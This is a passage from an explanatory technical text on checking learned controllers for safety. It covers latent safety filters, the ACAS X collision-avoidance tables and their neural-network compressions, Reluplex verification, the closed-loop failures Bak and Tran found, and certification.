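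The guarantee applies to all dangers combined. The filter on the planner's latent state met it, allowing 1.8% of dangerous actions overall, but it allowed 15% of those in which the block was the danger. The overall rate stayed low because most of the danger came from walls, which the filter handled better.

It also applies to one action at a time. If a planner proposes ten dangerous actions in a run and each has an independent 2% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

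In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), a user shows the robot a picture of what to avoid, such as objects swept into a certain part of a table, and the filter compares latent states with the picture. Conformal prediction sets a threshold for this comparison that is guaranteed to capture a chosen share of the situations users consider similar. The filter applies the same threshold to V, which the guarantee does not cover. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the errors in V are negligible.

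The 2% limit has a similar gap. Mootz and colleagues calibrated it on random actions, but in use the actions come from a planner searching for a way to the goal. The planner's dangerous actions may be the kind that the filter tends to miss, such as a shortcut past a block that the latent state doesn't contain. Mootz and colleagues list extending the guarantee to a planner's proposed actions as future work.

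## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking a neural network against a planned table

ACAS X is a family of systems that detect possible mid-air collisions and advise aircraft how to avoid them. It uses a probabilistic model that engineers can read, whereas latent safety filters use a model learned from images. Long before take-off, a computer uses the ACAS X model to work out the best advice for every situation and stores the results in a table of scores. This is called background planning. For an early version for unmanned aircraft, the table was too big for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it, but the networks may not always follow the table's plan.

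### Planning every encounter in advance

TCAS, the older system that large passenger aircraft carry worldwide, follows hand-written rules. It extends both flight paths in a straight line and tells the pilot to climb or descend if they pass too close too soon. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which one crew followed TCAS while the other followed an air traffic controller's conflicting instruction. The rules did not allow TCAS to reverse its advice in time.

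ACAS X replaces the rules with probabilities and penalties. Its model gives the probability of each next position after each possible instruction, or *advisory*, and allows for pilots who respond late. The system assigns a large penalty to a near-collision, a small one to an alert, and further penalties for reversing an earlier advisory. *Dynamic programming* then finds the advisory with the lowest expected penalty in every state, working backwards from the moment of the possible collision.

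As a small example, suppose that the other aircraft, the *intruder*, stays at level 0. If our aircraft is also at level 0 at the final moment, they collide, which carries a penalty of 100. Each step with an alert carries a penalty of 5. Without an alert, our aircraft has a 50% chance of staying at its level, a 25% chance of drifting up one level, and a 25% chance of drifting down one level. After "climb", it has an 80% chance of rising one level, a 10% chance of rising two, and a 10% chance of staying where it is. "Descend" works the same way in the other direction.

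One step before the end, waiting at level 0 costs 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average, and climbing costs 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15. At level 1, waiting costs 25 and climbing costs 5. At level 2, waiting costs nothing. The lowest costs at levels 0, 1 and 2 are therefore 15, 5 and 0, and the computer uses them to calculate the step before that:

| Our level, two steps before the end | Cost of waiting | Cost of climbing | Best choice |
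|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5 = 10 | 5 + 0.1 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 10.5 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 15 = 6.25 | 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.5 | Climb |

The best choice at level 0 is to wait, even though the aircraft are on course to collide. Our aircraft may drift up or down in the next step, which will show whether to climb or descend. Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same delay in a simplified version of ACAS X, and it surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

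An engineer can also test this explanation by lowering the cost of an alert from 5 to 1. Waiting at level 0 then costs 6 and climbing costs 2.9, so the best choice changes from waiting to climbing. The cost of alerts was therefore a real reason for waiting.

The real calculation may need 10 million states, but it took about ten minutes on a desktop computer in 2012. In flight, the system estimates the current state once a second and looks up the best advisory.

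### What an engineer can read from the table

Engineers can plot the best advisory for each combination of relative altitude and time to collision. In one of these plots, Kochenderfer and colleagues noticed that the simplified system never gave an alert in the last five seconds before a collision. This was because they had modelled pilots as always taking exactly five seconds to respond. When they changed the model to allow immediate responses, the alerts continued closer to the collision.

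Each score in the table is an average over more possible flight paths than there are particles in the universe, and the table doesn't record which paths gave an advisory a poor score. A plot shows only two variables at a time, while the table for unmanned aircraft has seven. The penalties used to calculate the scores came partly from six rounds of tuning, in which experts reviewed simulated encounters and asked for changes. "Alerts carry a penalty" may correctly explain an advisory, but the exact penalty reflects a compromise between preventing collisions and not disturbing pilots unnecessarily.

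The developers tested the system by replaying more than 100,000 recorded encounters. They also generated encounters from a statistical model fitted to radar data, because near-collisions are rare in the recordings. ACAS X had roughly half the collision risk of TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. However, it gave over a third more alerts on approaches to parallel runways, because its table was optimal for a planning model that did not include this normal procedure.

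### From one table to 45 networks

ACAS Xa, the system now approved for airliners, advises pilots to climb, descend or level off. It received approval for European airspace in March 2025, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. It has had a technical standard since December 2020 but did not have European approval when the guide came out in April 2025. The neural networks discussed below imitate an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so their failures are not evidence about ACAS Xa.

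The prototype's table covers 120 million states and five advisories: "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. Even after engineers removed most of the original states, the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified aircraft computers could handle perhaps 120 megabytes.

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) describes a single network trained to reproduce the table's scores, which reduced storage by a factor of 1,000. But computing an advisory took 50 times as long as looking it up. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) replaces the single network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous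 advisories. Only one runs at a time, so the array is slightly faster than the table.

A network can reproduce the table's scores closely and still select a different advisory. If the table scores a left turn at 10.0 and a right turn at 9.9, an error of 0.2 is enough to reverse the choice. The researchers therefore penalised errors more heavily if they lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. With this change, the single network matched 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, up from 72–74%. Its advisory still differed from the table's in 2.02% of all states, or about 2.4 million.

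Rudin's objection to imitations also applies here, although in this case the imitation is the black-box network. In those 2.4 million states, a reason taken from the table would support an advisory that the network did not give.

The heavier penalty also distorts contrastive explanations. Julian and colleagues found that it widened the gap in score between the best advisory and the next best. A network might therefore correctly score a left turn above a right turn but greatly exaggerate the difference. The table's scores are adjusted in flight to discourage the system from ending a strong turn too early, and because of the wider gap, the same adjustments were often too small to change the network's choice. The researchers fixed this by training the networks on the advisories that the table gives after the adjustments.

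Abrupt changes in the table's values caused other errors. When an alert is active and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if both flew straight, the table adds a penalty to "clear of conflict". The networks blurred the edge of this region and became less accurate elsewhere. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the networks' output with a formula that engineers can read.

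In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.451 near-collisions per 10,000, practically the same as the table's 1.472. The networks did better in some encounters because their outputs vary smoothly between states, while the table uses the nearest stored state. A network's departure from the table is therefore not always a mistake, but the table can't be used to explain it.

### Proving a property by cases

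In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) consider simulations insufficient to guarantee that a network will behave correctly, because simulations can check only a finite number of encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to prove statements about every input in a given range. The method works on networks made of *ReLU* units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

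Suppose a tiny network receives x, the intruder's sideways distance in kilometres, with negative values on the left. It has two units,

u₁ = max(0, x) and u₂ = max(0, −x).

The network gives "clear of conflict" a cost of 2 − u₁ − u₂ and a turn a cost of 0.9, and it advises whichever is cheaper. We want to prove that it always advises a turn if the intruder is within 1 km on either side. A counterexample would need x between −1 and 1 and u₁ + u₂ of at least 1.1. Each unit either passes its input on ("active") or outputs zero ("inactive"), which gives four cases:

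- **u₁ active, u₂ inactive:** x is at least 0, and the sum is x, which is at most 1.
- **u₁ inactive, u₂ active:** x is at most 0, and the sum is −x, which is at most 1.
- **Both active:** x must be 0, and the sum is 0.
- **Both inactive:** x must again be 0, and the sum is 0.

The sum never reaches 1.1, so there is no counterexample. Four short calculations have covered infinitely many positions.

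Within each case the network is linear, so a standard method called *simplex* can check it quickly. But the networks that Katz and colleagues checked have 300 units each, which gives 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them. It searches for a counterexample while temporarily allowing a unit's output not to match its input, then repairs the mismatch. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a unit only after repairing that unit five times.

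Reluplex also narrows the range of values each unit can take as it searches. In the small network, if x lies between 0.2 and 1, u₁ must be active and u₂ inactive, so neither needs a split. In the aircraft networks, once Reluplex had split about 10% of the units, the others often needed no split.

The program uses rounded decimal numbers for speed. Katz and colleagues checked regularly that the rounding errors stayed small, but they acknowledge that this doesn't fully guarantee the results. The proofs here are therefore slightly less certain than those for the four cases above.

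### What Reluplex found

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The table shows seven of them, with total computing times.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores well enough | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours (for the 41) |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
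| If the intruder is directly ahead, never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

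The other three properties, each for a single network, were also true.

The counterexample in the last row is the clearest evidence that a network departed from the plan, because the table behaves differently for the same input. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

By contrast, the researchers decided that the behaviour behind the 35 failures in the second row was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. They may well be right, but their decision shows that a proof also depends on people choosing the right property. When a property turns out to be false, the fault may be in the network or in what the engineers specified.

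A proved property such as "If the intruder is directly ahead, the aircraft will turn" helps people predict the system because it holds for every input in the stated range, which no number of sample rollouts could establish. But it doesn't explain why the network outputs a turn. The table contains that turn because the planner's model penalizes collisions, whereas the network receives no collision penalty and doesn't predict where the aircraft will go.

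### A correct advisory every second, and still a collision

Suppose an intruder is directly ahead and a network alternates between "strong left" and "strong right" every second. Each advisory satisfies the property that the aircraft must turn, but the turns cancel out and the aircraft flies almost straight into the intruder. A proof that rules this out has to include the aircraft's movement and the whole sequence of advisories.

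Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carried out this closed-loop analysis by working backwards from collisions:

1. They divided all the states with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally, and with no vertical separation, into 1,267,200 small regions.
2. For each region, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each advisory.
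3. They rounded these earlier states to a grid, ran the network at each grid point, and kept the points where it really gave that advisory.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 until no earlier states remained, which proves that the region can't be reached, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.
5. If they found such a path, they replayed it with the original network and no rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and tried again.

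The test conditions were as easy as possible for the network. Its sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. The search still usually found a real failure within a minute.

In one encounter, a fast intruder came into range of a slow aircraft. The network advised a turn at once, but the aircraft could not get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into danger. Bak and Tran rightly find the second encounter particularly worrying, since doing nothing would have been safe. A low average collision rate can hide such cases, because the system may prevent many collisions and still cause a few.

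A third encounter gives a clue to the cause. A few seconds before the near-collision, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right". At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, and its bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These two values describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran call the jump a strong candidate for the root cause. To confirm it, they would have to encode the bearing without a jump, retrain the network and replay the encounter.

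These failures don't show that the network departed from its table, because Bak and Tran don't report replaying the encounters with the table's own advisories. If those advisories also led the aircraft into danger, the fault would be in the plan or its model, and a network that copied the table perfectly would have the same fault.

Random simulation was much worse than the backward search at finding failures. With the aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters produced about 17 near-collisions on average. When the vertical separation was changing, most batches of that size produced none. The slowest intruder in any same-altitude failure from random simulation flew at 928 feet per second, but the backward search found a failure with an intruder flying at 390. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues improve on random simulation in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance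 Systems*. Their method needs only a simulator and looks for the most likely path to a failure using Monte Carlo tree search, which MuZero also uses to choose its moves.

Bak and Tran proved the system safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 miles per hour), which is faster than an airliner normally cruises. They found a failure at 964 feet per second. The proof also applies only to a version that rounds its inputs to the grid. Designers could fly that version, which would be easier to verify because it would behave like a large lookup table, the kind of system the network was built to replace.

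### Verifying larger systems

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units, so handling 300 was a large step in 2017. Verification tools have improved since then, and researchers have extended the approach to other kinds of network, such as the convolutional networks common in image recognition (*Conv-Reluplex*, 2026). But deep networks remain a challenge for traditional formal analysis of robots, according to Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026).

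The number of inputs also limits what can be checked. Bak and Tran's method only has to run the network, so it works for a network of any size, but it has to cover every combination of rounded inputs. This is feasible for five numbers that describe two aircraft. TD-MPC2's latent state contains 512 numbers, and even two possible values for each would give 2⁵¹² combinations. An engineer would also need to know which latent states correspond to a collision.

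One way to avoid listing every state is to find a *certificate*, a function that acts as a proof. For safety, the function must be zero or higher in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and it must never go from zero or higher to negative as the system moves. The system then can't reach an unsafe state. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how a neural network can learn a certificate from samples while a solver checks it using the full model, a check that latent safety filters lack.

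Checking the certificate everywhere can still take too much computation. If a simple check needs 100 points along each dimension, it needs 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check it during operation, and only in the region the system could soon reach. If the check fails, a monitor gives a warning early enough for a backup to take over. They demonstrated this on a simulated satellite rendezvous. The method gives a series of short-term proofs during operation instead of one proof beforehand, and the guarantee holds only if the monitor's estimate of the reachable region is correct and the check finishes in time.

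### Certification and the pilot

Kochenderfer and colleagues saw certification as a major advantage of the table. Authorities can standardise and certify the table and give it to every manufacturer, and later updates replace its numbers without changing any code. According to EUROCONTROL, collision avoidance equipment must meet detailed performance standards to be certified. A 2025 EU regulation requires aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers to have either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. The requirement does not apply to unmanned aircraft.

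Replacing the table with a network raises new questions for certification. Katz and colleagues argue that developers must prove that no input can produce an erroneous alert. In 2018, Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified aircraft systems unprecedented. Standards for machine learning in aviation are now in development. The European aviation standards body EUROCAE (2024) has opened ED-324, a draft from its AI working group, to public consultation.

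The crew remains responsible for the flight whatever the system advises. The US Federal Aviation Administration warns in *AC 90 120* that collision avoidance equipment alone "does not ensure safe separation in every case". But a pilot has only seconds to respond, too little time to compare scores or look at predicted flight paths, so the advisory has to be clear without an explanation. An earlier version of TCAS announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell the pilot to climb or descend more slowly. Some pilots did the opposite and made the situation worse. Version 7.1 announces "Level off, level off" instead.
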